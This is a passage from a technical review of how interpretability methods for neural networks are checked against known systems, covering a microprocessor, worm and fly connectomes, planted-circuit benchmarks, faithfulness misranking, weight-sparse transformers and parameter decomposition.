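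A companion test on capital cities shows that a convincing group of neurons can still have the wrong label. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the right answer's lead by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. The effect also carried over to rephrased and new questions. But replacing the neurons' activity with values from questions about other capitals made almost no difference, because their activity hardly varied between questions. The model's answers depended on their constant output, and Yavuz found no evidence that they carried information about any particular capital. By contrast, the effects of the neurons for the two-step questions carried over to rephrasings of the same question but were much weaker on other questions, as one would expect if they contributed something specific to the original question's content.

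## Checks against systems whose workings are known or measured

Yavuz had to run another experiment on the same model to discover that the capital-city neurons had the wrong label. Researchers have no independent record of what each part of a language model does, so they usually have to check one method against another. For a few other systems, they do have something close to such a record. Engineers know what each part of a microprocessor is for, biologists can kill a neuron in a worm and watch how the worm moves, and AI researchers can build a network around a mechanism they choose.

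### Neuroscience methods on a microprocessor

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, a processor from the Apple I and other early computers, as if it were a brain. Another team had already photographed the chip, traced the wiring of its 3,510 transistors and built a simulator accurate enough to run video games. Jonas and Kording used a simulation of the chip to study it as it started up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

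First they removed transistors one at a time. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games, and removing any one of the remaining 385 stopped one or two games. If removing a transistor stops only Donkey Kong, that transistor is necessary for that game but not for the other two. If removing a different transistor stops only Space Invaders, the two form a double dissociation, which neuroscientists treat as good evidence of specialization.

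No transistor is specific to Donkey Kong, because the chip's transistors carry out simple operations, such as adding two binary digits, that any program may use. Suppose Donkey Kong has to subtract two numbers as it starts and the other two games don't. Removing a transistor from the subtraction circuit would stop only Donkey Kong among the three, but it would also stop a fourth game that had to subtract. The measurement would be correct, but listing which of the three games need the transistor is too coarse a way to describe what it does. Jonas and Kording think the experiment would have been more informative if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation. A head that seems specific to one of six language tasks could be mislabelled in the same way.

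The other methods gave a mixture of true, false and unhelpful results.

| Method | Result | What the chip's design shows |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping transistors by their wiring | Several types, including one that stores the chip's state | The groups partly match real functions, but all the transistors are physically alike |
| Comparing activity with the screen | Five example transistors strongly track the brightness of the latest pixel | None of the five is directly related to that brightness |
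| Granger causality between regions | The decoder affects the status bits, and the registers affect the accumulator | Both are true |
| Granger causality between regions | Two parts of the decoder communicate in Donkey Kong, and the accumulator doesn't affect the registers in Pitfall | Both are false |
| Reducing all activity to six components | Some components follow the clock and the read-write signal | Both signals are real, but they explain little about how the chip computes |

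Jonas and Kording conclude that the methods find interesting structure but don't reveal how the chip processes information. They also conclude that more data wouldn't help, because they already had complete data on the chip.

Jonas and Kording accept that a chip differs from a brain. A typical neuron has far more inputs than a transistor, brains can often compensate for damage, and evolution doesn't work like a team of engineers. But they argue that many of these differences should make the chip easier to study, because it is deterministic, small and completely accessible. They see little reason to expect the same methods to give more meaningful results on a brain.

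The study's limits matter more for AI. Jonas and Kording used basic versions of each method, recorded only the start of each game, and didn't try copying activity from one run into another, the main tool for studying language models. They also set a high standard by looking for the kind of explanation an engineering student learns, from registers down to logic gates. Someone who only wanted to know which transistors store the chip's state would have learned something from the wiring alone.

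### Predicting which worm neurons matter

The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists have mapped nearly all the connections between them. In *Network control principles predict neuron function in the Caenorhabditis elegans connectome*, Yan, Vértes and colleagues (2017) used this wiring diagram to predict which neurons the worm needs in order to move, then tested the predictions by killing some of those neurons.

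They studied how the worm responds to a gentle touch. The signal starts in a few touch-sensing neurons and spreads through a network of 279 neurons to 95 muscles. The network is so dense that killing any one class of neuron still leaves a path from the sensors to every muscle. Checking for broken paths therefore predicts nothing. Yan and colleagues instead asked how many muscles the sensors could control independently. They used a linear model of the network:

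$$\dot{x} = A x + B u, \qquad y = C x$$

Here $x$ is the activity of every neuron and muscle, $A$ contains the wiring, $B$ feeds outside signals $u$ into the touch sensors, and $C$ picks out the muscles $y$. The number of muscles that the signals can control independently is the rank of the matrix

$$[\,CB,\; CAB,\; CA^2B,\; \dots\,]$$

which is the number of independent directions in which the muscles can be pushed. Suppose one neuron feeds two muscles, with weights of 2 and 3. Its signal reaches both, but the second muscle always moves 1.5 times as much as the first. The only nonzero column of the matrix is $(2, 3)$, so the rank is 1 and the worm could not bend one muscle without the other.

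In the intact network, 89 of the 95 muscles were independently controllable. Yan and colleagues removed each of 103 classes of neuron from the model in turn, and only nine removals reduced that number. Biologists already knew that eight of the nine classes were involved in movement. The ninth was a single neuron called PDB, which nobody had linked to movement. It is one of five neurons that carry independent signals to a group of seven muscles. Without it there are four signals, so the worm can control only four of those muscles independently.

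Yan and colleagues used a laser to kill the neuron PDB in 43 worms and compared them with worms that had gone through the same procedure without losing the neuron. Worms normally make their deepest turns towards the belly. The intact worms made 81.9% of their deepest turns in that direction and the worms without PDB made 63.8%, a difference that chance would rarely produce.

PDB connects directly to muscles, so its effect on movement isn't very surprising. The predictions for a class of six motor neurons called DD are a harder test, because biologists thought that all six had similar wiring. In the model, removing DD04, DD05 or DD06 reduced the number of controllable muscles, while removing DD01, DD02 or DD03 didn't. DD04, DD05 and DD06 belong to a set of 13 neurons that drive 15 muscles, so losing one neuron means one fewer controllable muscle. DD01, DD02 and DD03 belong to a set of 27 neurons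 that drive 16 muscles, so the set can lose one neuron without reducing that number. Yan and colleagues killed four of the six neurons, one per worm. Losing DD04 or DD05 reduced tail movement and losing DD02 or DD03 had no significant effect, as the model predicted, whereas a rule that every motor neuron matters would have been wrong about DD02 and DD03.

These are some of the best results obtained from wiring alone, because the predictions were specific and came before the experiments. But they cover only five killed neurons, and the theory predicts only that movement will be impaired, not how. Its predictions also depend on what the researchers choose as the target of control. With muscles as the target, the model failed to identify three classes of neurons that biologists already knew to be important. It identified them only when Yan and colleagues made the motor neurons the target.

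The linear model is another weakness. Yan and colleagues point out that if the linear version of a system is controllable along some path, the real nonlinear system is too. This supports predictions that a neuron is dispensable. It doesn't support predictions that losing a neuron causes damage, because the real worm could keep control that the linear model loses. Yan and colleagues cite simulations of nonlinear networks that agree with the linear predictions, but a prediction about any particular neuron still has to be tested by killing that neuron.

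### Measured signals and the wiring diagram

Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, tested the worm's wiring diagram more directly. They used light to switch on one neuron at a time and recorded how the others responded over the next 30 seconds. Across 113 worms, they covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two thirds of all pairs in the head. The responses measure effective connectivity, since a signal may pass through other neurons on the way.

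Only 1,310 pairs, or 6%, met a strict standard for a reliable response. Directly wired pairs were more likely to meet it than pairs with longer paths between them. But a large fraction of directly wired pairs met an equally strict standard for having no response.

Comparing responses with single connections leaves out signals that travel by indirect routes, so Randi and colleagues simulated the whole network. They used synapse counts for the strength of each connection and gene activity for its sign (whether it excites or inhibits). Pairs that the simulation predicted would respond strongly did tend to have larger responses. But its predictions of the size of each response had an $R^2$ below zero, which means they were less accurate than predicting the average response for every pair.

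One possible cause of the poor agreement was that the assumed strengths and signs of the connections were wrong. For example, the neuron AFD has the machinery to inhibit another neuron, AIY, but in practice excites it because it also releases a different kind of chemical. Fitting all the strengths and signs to the measurements, without adding any connections, improved the agreement, but it remained poor. Another possible cause was that neurons can release chemicals that drift to other cells without crossing a synapse, and no wiring diagram includes these routes. In mutant worms that lacked one of the main ways of releasing these chemicals, fewer pairs of neurons responded, and the responses matched the wiring somewhat better, though still poorly.

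The worms in this experiment were immobilized and less active than normal, so some connections that appeared inactive may be active in a moving worm. Responses also varied between trials and between animals. Even so, the measured map predicted the worms' spontaneous brain activity better than models based on anatomy did.

Yan and colleagues had more success with the same wiring because they asked an easier question. Whether losing a neuron reduces control depends mainly on which connections exist, while the size of a response depends on the strength and sign of every connection along the path. Hubs, another coarse property of the wiring, are also informative. According to *Synchronization properties in C. elegans*, brain-wide recordings have linked hubs to correlations across the whole brain, and inhibiting several hubs disrupted those correlations. The same paper describes the exact relationship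 between wiring, activity and behaviour as unresolved.

Researchers who study a language model have two advantages over those who study worms. They know the strength and sign of every weight, and all signals inside the network travel through its connections. The failure of the worm simulation therefore gives little reason to doubt that the weights determine what a model does, but more reason to distrust any analysis that uses only part of this information, such as a graph that records which components are connected but omits the signs.

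### Adding a task or published knowledge

Knowing a circuit's task can make up for some of what its wiring diagram leaves out. In 2024, Lappalainen and colleagues built a model of the part of the fruit fly's brain that detects visual motion. They took the connections among 64 types of cell from the wiring diagram, then set the unknown properties of the cells and synapses by training the model to detect motion, without letting it add connections. The activity of the model's cells agreed with measurements from 26 earlier studies, which the training had not used.

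This works better than simulating the worm from its anatomy because the task rules out most of the possible settings. But it requires knowing the task. Biologists were already confident that these cells detect motion, and they lack that knowledge for most of the brain. Lappalainen and colleagues also found that the approach is more likely to succeed when connections are sparse, and transformers' connections are not sparse.

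*Neural circuit function inference with LLMs* (Yin and Cardona, 2026) uses published knowledge in place of the task. The fly's brain has about 9,000 types of cell, and experiments have established the functions of only a few hundred. For each type, the paper's system, LLantia, gives a language model a description of the cell's direct connections, its estimated influence on other cells and theirs on it, and what is known about those cells. The model then writes a hypothesis about what the cell does. The estimated influence of one cell on another is the product of the connection weights along each path between them, with a sign for excitation or inhibition.

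Yin and Cardona tested the system on 488 cell types whose function is known, leaving what was known about each cell out of its prompt. They converted each hypothesis and the published descriptions into vectors that represent their meaning, then measured the cosine similarity between them. A hypothesis was usually closer to the description of the right cell than to those of other cells, by a median of 0.088.

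This result doesn't show how many of the 488 hypotheses were right. Two of the paper's examples, from a test in which the model received no information about other cells' functions, give some idea of the scale. For a well-known motion detector, the model correctly described a response to movement in a particular direction, and the similarity was 0.55. For a cell that makes the fly extend its mouthparts to feed, the model described a vague "decision gate" that favours the left side, without naming any sense or movement, yet the similarity was 0.40. Yin and Cardona acknowledge that they haven't systematically checked whether similar vectors mean matching functions.

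The language model's answers might also have come from descriptions of the cells in its training data. When Yin and Cardona replaced all the cells' names with dummy names but kept the known functions of the other cells, the scores stayed close to the originals, so they did not depend mainly on the names. When they removed the known functions and the other cells' names, 77% of the scores fell. The system therefore seems to rely heavily on the known functions of a cell's neighbours, and it would be useful to compare it with a rule that copies the known function of the most strongly connected neighbour.

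One prediction matched results published in June 2026, after the language model's release, so the model can't have been trained on them. The system described a cell called LoVPN as a visual detector that responds when there is little input from other senses, and named LHPV6m1 as one of the cells that inhibit it. The paper reported that LoVPN responded more strongly to light once the fly had lost its antennae, and that silencing LHPV6m1 improved visual learning. The match is impressive, but it is a single case, and the experiment didn't test the hypothesis's other claims, which were about vertical bars, small objects and the tagging of memories.

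### Networks with a planted mechanism

Artificial networks allow a cleaner test, because researchers can choose the mechanism in advance. Tracr, a compiler introduced by Lindner and colleagues in 2023, turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. One such program might calculate what fraction of the letters so far are "x". In the compiled network, an MLP block writes 1 wherever the letter is "x" and 0 elsewhere, and an attention head averages those numbers over the positions so far. If a method infers a different role for either component, it has made an error.

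But compiled networks are unrealistically tidy. The compiler normally gives each variable its own directions in the residual stream, so there is no superposition and almost no interference. A method could therefore pass every test on compiled networks and still fail on a network trained on data.

InterpBench (2024) is a collection of networks trained to implement known algorithms. Its designers assigned each variable in an algorithm to particular components of a network. They then trained the network for high interchange intervention accuracy, so that swapping a component's activity would have the same effect as swapping its variable in the algorithm. The training also penalized effects of the other components on the output. The networks' weights look more like those of an ordinary trained network, but researchers still know which components carry out the algorithm.

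Even here, a "known circuit" can be ambiguous. InterpBench specifies components, but many circuit-finding methods look for edges, the connections between components. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) converted one InterpBench circuit into edges. Copying the listed connections gave 30 edges, but they needed 587 to reproduce what the circuit's components contribute. A method's score on such a network could depend heavily on which list counts as the right answer.

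The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), introduced by Mueller and colleagues in 2025, ranks methods on a common set of tasks and models in two competitions. The first is for methods of finding the components and connections behind a behaviour, ranked mostly by the faithfulness of their circuits at a range of sizes. The second is for methods of finding where a model stores a particular variable of an algorithm. In the results published with the benchmark, attribution methods and methods that learn which edges to keep did best in the first competition. Distributed alignment search did best in the second, where features from sparse autoencoders were no better than ordinary neurons.

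Most of MIB's models are ordinary language models with no planted mechanism, so the reliability of its first ranking depends on how well faithfulness measures the quality of a circuit.

### When faithfulness prefers the worse circuit

Geng and colleagues tested that. Replacing everything outside a circuit gives the components inside it unusual inputs, a change the researchers call context distortion. A circuit might then score well because it handles those inputs rather than because it captures what the model normally does.

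They compared pairs of circuits of equal size on two measures. The first was faithfulness, based on the KL divergence between the full model's probabilities and the circuit's on 100 prompts:

$$F(S) = -\,\text{average of } D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_{\text{model}} \,\Vert\, p_S\big)$$

where $p_S$ is the output of circuit $S$ with everything outside it replaced. The second, $Q(S)$, was the share of another 100 prompts on which the circuit gave the same answer as the full model. For $Q$, they always replaced the outside activity by resampling. For $F$, they used resampling, averages or zeros. Faithfulness misranks a pair if it prefers the circuit with the lower $Q$.

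Four tasks came with circuits that people had found in small language models. They were IOI, completing acronyms, completing the documentation of Python functions, and Greater-Than, in which the model completes a sentence like "The war lasted from 1741 to 17" with a later year. For Greater-Than, $Q$ was the share of answers that were later years. Another ten tasks came from InterpBench.

In the first experiment, Geng and colleagues made new circuits without a search method, by swapping some of a known circuit's components or edges for others from outside it. In the second, they used the circuits that four search methods returned: ACDC, EAP and EAP-IG (which both use gradients), and Edge-SP, which learns which edges to keep. The table gives the share of pairs that faithfulness misranked on the language-model tasks, with the average loss in $Q$ from following a wrong ranking, in percentage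 points, in brackets.

| Circuits compared | Resampling | Averages | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited, IOI | 6.1% (2.8) | 24.7% (6.3) | 19.5% (15.0) |
| Edited, Greater-Than | 4.4% (1.2) | 6.2% (1.1) | 53.4% (25.5) |
| Edited, Python documentation | 5.6% (1.5) | 12.7% (3.6) | 18.6% (5.5) |
| Edited, acronyms | 7.8% (4.0) | 20.2% (15.7) | 33.8% (25.5) |
| Found by EAP | 15.9% (1.8) | 23.1% (2.6) | 44.1% (4.1) |
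| Found by EAP-IG | 24.4% (1.1) | 46.2% (1.5) | 37.6% (1.4) |
| Found by ACDC | 20.6% (0.9) | 25.2% (1.3) | 39.9% (1.4) |
| Found by Edge-SP | 13.2% (2.0) | 18.8% (4.3) | 42.9% (11.8) |

When the researchers replaced everything outside the circuit with zeros, the ranking of edited Greater-Than circuits was slightly worse than chance. Li and Subramani had found that zero and mean ablation largely agreed about heads and MLP blocks, but they removed a small circuit and kept the rest of the model. Here the researchers kept a small circuit and replaced the rest, so the choice of replacement affected nearly everything the circuit received.

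Changing the formula for faithfulness didn't solve the problem. With resampling, scores based on KL divergence misranked 18.0% of the pairs from search methods, compared with 17.6% for scores based on probabilities and 16.4% for scores based on logits.

To test whether the replaced activity was responsible, Geng and colleagues selected 100 misranked pairs of circuits from the search methods. In each pair, the preferred circuit was worse by at least half a point, and the misranking recurred on a second set of prompts. They then restored the full model's normal signals on some connections outside the circuits, leaving the circuits unchanged. For each pair, they tried up to 50 random selections of connections and checked the successful ones on the second set of prompts.

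This reversed the wrong preference in 96 of the 100 pairs, including 49 of the 50 that had used resampling. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the groups of connections was enough, and the typical repair affected the inputs to only one component.

The experiment is good evidence that the replaced activity can determine which circuit scores higher. It is weaker evidence that restoring normal activity makes faithfulness more accurate, because a pair counted as repaired if even one of its selections gave the right circuit the higher score on both sets of prompts. Applying the same 50 attempts to pairs that faithfulness had ranked correctly would show how easily restoration can make a correct ranking wrong. Geng and colleagues present restoration as a diagnosis rather than a better score, since the restored signals may supply information that the circuit couldn't compute by itself.

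### Is agreement with the model a fair standard?

All these results treat $Q$ as the truth about which circuit is better, and there are several reasons to doubt that it always is.

$Q$ counts only the top answer. Suppose the full model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.51 and "John" 0.49. Circuit A gives them 0.49 and 0.51, and circuit B gives them 0.99 and 0.01. A's KL divergence is 0.0008 and B's is 1.57, so A scores far better on faithfulness. But B scores better on $Q$, because A's top answer is "John". Most people would call A the better copy of the model. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that the two measures can disagree for this reason, but argue that what matters is whether the losses are large.

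With resampling, the differences between misranked circuits are usually small. Each prompt is tested with activity from three other prompts, so a difference of a third of a point can come from one answer in 300. Among the edited circuits for the language-model tasks, the median loss was 1 point, and only 333 of 2,879 misranked pairs lost 5 points or more. Many of the others might swap places on a new set of prompts. Small differences probably also explain why EAP-IG, whose circuits were often very good, had the highest rate of misranking with resampling. Its circuits averaged 98.1% on $Q$ for IOI and 99.7% for Greater-Than, so there was little difference between them to detect. The range of 13.2% to 24.4% is therefore a reason for caution when choosing between similar circuits, but it overstates the rate of serious mistakes.

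With zeros, the losses were much larger. The median was 14 points, and about two thirds of the misranked pairs of edited circuits lost at least 5. But $Q$ always uses resampling, so it isn't a neutral way to compare resampling with zeros. If $Q$ used zeros, resampling might give the wrong rankings. The circuits in $Q$ also receive distorted inputs, as do those in $F$.

The planted circuits help here because they provide an answer that doesn't depend on $Q$. On one InterpBench task, Geng and colleagues replaced three quarters of the planted circuit with other edges, in 30 different ways. The planted circuit agreed with the full model on 99.9% of answers, and the altered ones on an average of 10.8%. Yet the altered circuit scored better on faithfulness all 30 times when faithfulness was measured with zeros, a result that no plausible choice of standard would justify. It never scored better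 when faithfulness was measured with resampling.

In another InterpBench task, replacing three quarters of the planted circuit's edges lowered $Q$ only from 97.3% to 90.2%, so someone who relied on $Q$ would think the altered circuits had recovered most of the mechanism. Geng and colleagues say that $Q$ tests whether a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour and can't establish that it has the right mechanism. Circuits found by people don't always do well either. The published circuit for Python documentation matched the full model on only 34% of answers.

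Their detailed counts are also more favorable to faithfulness than their headline result. In 810 comparisons across the 14 tasks, they compared the original circuit with one that had half or three quarters of its parts replaced. With resampling, faithfulness misranked none of these pairs. It can evidently distinguish a badly damaged circuit from the original, and its errors occur when the alternatives are closer. A small lead in faithfulness, whether between two circuits or two methods in a benchmark, is therefore weak evidence that the leader is closer to the model's real mechanism.

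## Making a network's connections easier to interpret

Planted circuits make it easier to judge an interpretation, but they don't make an ordinary model's connections easier to follow. To do that, some researchers train networks with very few connections, and others rewrite an existing network's weights as a sum of simpler parts.

### Training with few connections

In an ordinary (dense) transformer, nearly every weight is nonzero, so each neuron takes input from every coordinate of the residual stream. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained transformers at OpenAI in which most weights are exactly zero. In the sparsest, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

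Their training procedure adds one step to ordinary training. After every update, it keeps the largest weights in each matrix, ignoring their signs, and sets the rest to zero. If a matrix held 0.9, −0.05, 0.3 and −0.7 and could keep two weights, it would become 0.9, 0, 0 and −0.7. The procedure still computes updates for the zeroed weights, so a connection can return if it becomes useful. The number of weights it keeps falls gradually from all of them to the target, usually over the first half of training.

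A neuron with only a few connections can't spread a concept across hundreds of coordinates, which favors representing each concept in its own place. Gao says in *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* that the main advantage of sparse weights is certainty that the interactions are sparse and contain no interference weights.

Gao and colleagues trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a program. For each task, they used a pruning algorithm to try to find the smallest set of nodes that could do the task while every other node was fixed at its average activity. Each node was a single unit, such as a neuron or one coordinate of a head's query, and each edge was a single nonzero weight. The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of a dense model that predicted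 code equally well, when both were compared at the same task performance. Removing a circuit from the otherwise intact model severely damaged its performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

One circuit, with 12 nodes and 9 edges, determines whether a string closes with a single or a double quotation mark. One neuron in the first MLP block detects an opening quotation mark of either kind, and a second is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string. The circuit's four main components have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, so someone might have found it without knowing the task.

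Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two, and the researchers used it to predict the model's mistakes. The circuit averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far and closes two brackets if the average is high enough. Suppose the signal is 1 at each open bracket and 0 elsewhere, and the threshold is 0.15. A nested list with two open brackets in 10 tokens averages 0.2, and a flat list of the same length averages 0.1, so the circuit closes both correctly. But a nested list of 20 tokens also averages 0.1, so the circuit closes only one bracket. As predicted, the full sparse model failed on long nested lists. It also closed two brackets on a flat list when a comment before the list contained unmatched open brackets. Few circuits in language models have led to such specific predictions about new inputs.

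### What sparsity costs

The bracket circuit was much harder to isolate. Its six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could trace it without data from the task. In the more complicated circuits, concepts are still spread over several nodes that also have other functions.

If the total number of weights stays the same, setting more of them to zero makes circuits smaller but the model worse. Making the model wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed makes the circuits smaller and the model better, because those weights can be placed among more possible connections. But the researchers haven't managed to keep the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

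Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Graphics processors are fast because they multiply large blocks of neighbouring numbers, and scattered nonzero weights don't form such blocks. Better software could make this kind of sparse model more efficient, but Gao and colleagues don't expect it ever to be as efficient as a dense one.

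### Small circuits that misdescribe the model

A small circuit can also misrepresent how the model works. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, trained two-layer sparse models on short stories and mostly reproduced the finding that their circuits are smaller. Drori then pruned a model for a nonsense task, following a sentence about a boy with "is" and one about a girl with "when". A circuit of about 30 nodes did this with over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 nodes for choosing "he" or "she". The model had presumably never learned the nonsense rule, so the pruning algorithm had assembled a mechanism from parts that do other things.

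Some nodes had different roles after pruning. One responded to male names in the full model and to female names in the pruned one. In another circuit, a head that normally attends to the name attended equally to every token, because the remaining nodes were active only on names.

Drori also pruned models for sentences like "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", in which the two people always had different genders. A circuit could predict the pronoun correctly by matching the first name's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. The full model was right on 81% of sentences where both people had the same gender, so it must mostly have been matching the first name. Yet many of the 77 successful pruning runs produced circuits that chose the opposite of the second name's gender and nearly always failed on those sentences.

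Drori blames the pruning algorithm, not sparse training. Drori replaced missing nodes with zeros, which gave smaller circuits, but suspects that using averages, as Gao and colleagues did, would have been more faithful. Drori's criticism affects the bracket result less than the 16-fold difference. The full model made the predicted bracket mistakes, whereas the 16-fold difference depends on the pruned circuits being the right ones.

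### Explaining a single weight

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) avoid pruning by removing one weight at a time and leaving the rest of the model intact. To find the inputs on which a weight matters, they collect the tokens where removing it changes the model's predictions most. They give these tokens, with the surrounding text, to a language model, which writes up to 100 short Python functions that each predict the positions where the weight should matter.

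To test a function $f$, the researchers remove the weight everywhere except at the positions that $f$ names, and then everywhere except at the positions it excludes. If $L_0$ is the normal loss, $L_\varnothing$ the loss without the weight, and $L_f$ the loss with the weight restored only where $f$ says it matters, then

$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{L_f - L_0}{L_\varnothing - L_0}$$

The *inverse* is the recovery when the weight is restored only at the positions the explanation doesn't name. Suppose removing a weight raises the loss from 2.3400 to 2.3410. Restoring it at the named positions lowers the loss to 2.3401, while restoring it at the others lowers the loss only to 2.3409. The recovery is then 0.9 and the inverse is 0.1. An explanation passes if its recovery is at least 0.75, its inverse is at most 0.25, and it names no more than half of all positions. Without the limits on the inverse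 and the number of positions, the explanation "this weight always matters" would pass for every weight.

The table shows the percentage of nonzero weights, sampled from MLP blocks, that have a passing explanation. The last column counts a weight only if its average score over ten new sets of text is reliably above the passing threshold.

| Model | Same text | New text | Ten new sets |
|---|---|---|---|
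| Sparse, Python code | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Sparse, short stories | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Dense, short stories | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Dense, Pythia-70M | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

The paper's abstract gives a range of 12% to 31% for the sparse models, but the figures from the strictest test are only 15.0% and 9.6%. Both are still far above the figures for dense models. Part of the gap could arise because single weights in dense models have tiny effects that are hard to measure, but this can't explain all of it, since the sparse models also did better among weights with effects of similar size.

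One weight in the Python model matters when the current word is "import" or "from", with a recovery of 100% and an inverse of 0%. A label for a neuron can be too coarse. For example, one neuron that responds to numbers has nine nonzero input weights, and the explanations for some of them distinguish between one-, two- and three-digit numbers.

Most explanations only check for particular tokens, and Python functions of this kind can't easily express meaning or keep track of a long passage, so the true share of interpretable weights could be higher. But an explanation describes when a weight matters, not what it does. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also say that the great majority of parameters in the sparse models have an explanation, but this is mostly because they count weights that are zero as explained. If 1% of a model's weights are nonzero and only 15% of those have an explanation, more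 than 99% of all its weights still count as explained.

### Splitting weights into simpler parts

Parameter decomposition starts from a dense model and doesn't retrain it. The interpretability company Goodfire published the most developed version in May 2026, in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Braun, Clive-Griffin, Sharkey and colleagues, 2026). The method, adversarial parameter decomposition, rewrites each weight matrix as a sum:

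$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^\top + \Delta$$

Each part $u_c v_c^\top$ is a rank-one matrix, so it reads one direction, $v_c$, and writes one direction, $u_c$. The remainder $\Delta$ is whatever the parts do not reproduce. A singular value decomposition also produces rank-one parts, but it depends only on the matrix, and its directions must be perpendicular. Here the parts depend on their effect on the model's output, and there can be more of them than the matrix has rows or columns, so they can separate mechanisms that are in superposition.

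A second neural network learns to predict how much each part matters at each token. It gives part $c$ an importance $g_c$ between 0, for a part the model can do without on this input, and 1, for a part it needs. To check these predictions, the method runs the model with altered weights:

$$W' = \sum_c m_c \, u_c v_c^\top + m_\Delta \Delta, \qquad g_c \le m_c \le 1$$

A part with an importance of 1 stays at full strength, while a part with an importance of 0 can have any strength from 0 to 1. $\Delta$ always has an importance of 0. The model's output should stay nearly the same for every permitted combination of strengths.

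It isn't enough to remove all the supposedly unneeded parts together. Suppose part A adds 5 to the logit of "Paris" and part B subtracts 5. Their joint contribution is

$$5m_A - 5m_B$$

Suppose that, with parts A and B both at full strength, removing A alone lowers a logit by 5, removing B alone raises it by 5, and removing both leaves it unchanged. A test that only removes them together would wrongly suggest that the model needs neither. If the two parts can be set independently, the only way to guarantee an unchanged output is to mark both as needed.

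Cancellation like this can mislead a search for circuits. In a reply to Drori's post, a researcher who works on parameter decomposition argued that removing enough nodes from a very large graph can produce almost any result. The search can choose important nodes whose effects cancel to give that result.

Testing every combination of strengths is impossible, so the method tries random combinations and ones chosen to do the most damage. It finds the damaging ones by gradient ascent, adjusting the strengths step by step to make the output as wrong as possible. Training then balances several goals:

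- the output should survive both the random and the damaging combinations;
- as few parts as possible should be important on each input;
- each part should be important on as few inputs as possible, so that one part doesn't combine unrelated jobs;
- $\Delta$ should be small.

The test is strict about parts that cancel each other out, but it can miss parts that act as backups. In the earlier example of a neuron that outputs $\min(1, a + b)$, once the method has marked the part that supplies $a$ as needed, it doesn't need to mark the part that supplies $b$. A part can therefore count as unneeded because another part is already doing the same job.

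### A four-layer language model

Braun and colleagues applied the method to a language model with four layers and 67 million weights, of which about 28 million are outside the token embeddings. They split its 24 weight matrices into 38,912 parts. Only 9,972 had any noticeable importance, and an average of 205 were active at each token.

The table shows how well the parts reproduce the model without $\Delta$. The last column gives the share of its original training that the model had completed when it had the same loss as the parts.

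| Parts in use | Loss | Share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts at full strength | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Unneeded parts at random strengths | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only parts with an importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only parts with an importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

At a loss of 2.94, the typical probability of the right token is about a fifth lower than in the original. That is a fairly small difference for a model using about 2% of its active parts. But the original had reached the same loss after 11.8% of its training, so this model is missing much of what the original learned afterwards.

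Damaging combinations are a harder test. The KL divergence from the original output was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for the worst combination and 25.3 after 160 steps. Braun and colleagues say the decomposition is "clearly not at all robust" to 160 steps or more. They also argue that complete robustness isn't desirable. One reason, given in the reply to Drori, is that an adversary with enough freedom can exploit random noise to break even a faithful circuit. But the method then requires a judgement about how strong to make the adversary, which affects which parts count as needed.

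The researchers also compared the method with transcoders by replacing all four MLP blocks at once. With each method trained as usual, parameter decomposition lost less accuracy for the same number of active parts. This comparison favours parameter decomposition, because it is usually trained to preserve the model's final output, while transcoders are trained to reproduce each layer's output. When both methods were trained for the same goal, parameter decomposition no longer beat transcoders in every case, but its results depended less on which goal was used.

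Its parts were about as easy to interpret as features from ordinary transcoders, once the researchers ignored importances below 0.1. It was also clearly more stable. Transcoders given more features tend to split broad features into narrower ones, but when Braun and colleagues allowed between half and four times as many parts, the number in use stayed about the same.

### Attention spread over several heads

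The parts of an attention layer can extend across all its heads, so the method doesn't assume that each head has a role of its own. As with features, the attention score of a head $h$ is a sum over pairs, here of query parts and key parts (leaving aside the effect of distance):

$$\text{score}_h = \sum_c \sum_{c'} (v_c \cdot x)\,(u_c^h \cdot u_{c'}^h)\,(v_{c'} \cdot y)$$

Here $x$ is the stream at the position that attends, $y$ is the stream at the position it may attend to, and $u_c^h$ is the section of a part's output that belongs to head $h$. The model's second attention layer uses 15 query parts and 48 key parts, which make 720 pairs.

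One head in that layer gives about 60% of its attention to the previous token, so researchers would normally call it a "previous token head". The decomposition attributes this behaviour to one query part and one key part that are active on nearly every token and have substantial weights in several heads. Removing the query part greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing any other query part changed it very little. Leaving out the pair's contribution also eliminated attention to recent tokens in every head that had much of it. The label was therefore incomplete, because other heads contribute to this behaviour and this head also has other functions. The same query part, paired with a different key part, makes most of the heads attend to punctuation and line breaks.

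Another query part can be highly active without mattering much. It responds strongly to verbs such as "is" and "seems", but it usually matters only when "it", "there" or "here" comes before the verb, because those words activate matching key parts. After "she" or "they", the query part is just as active, but no matching key part is active, so removing it has little effect.

### Six parts or 150

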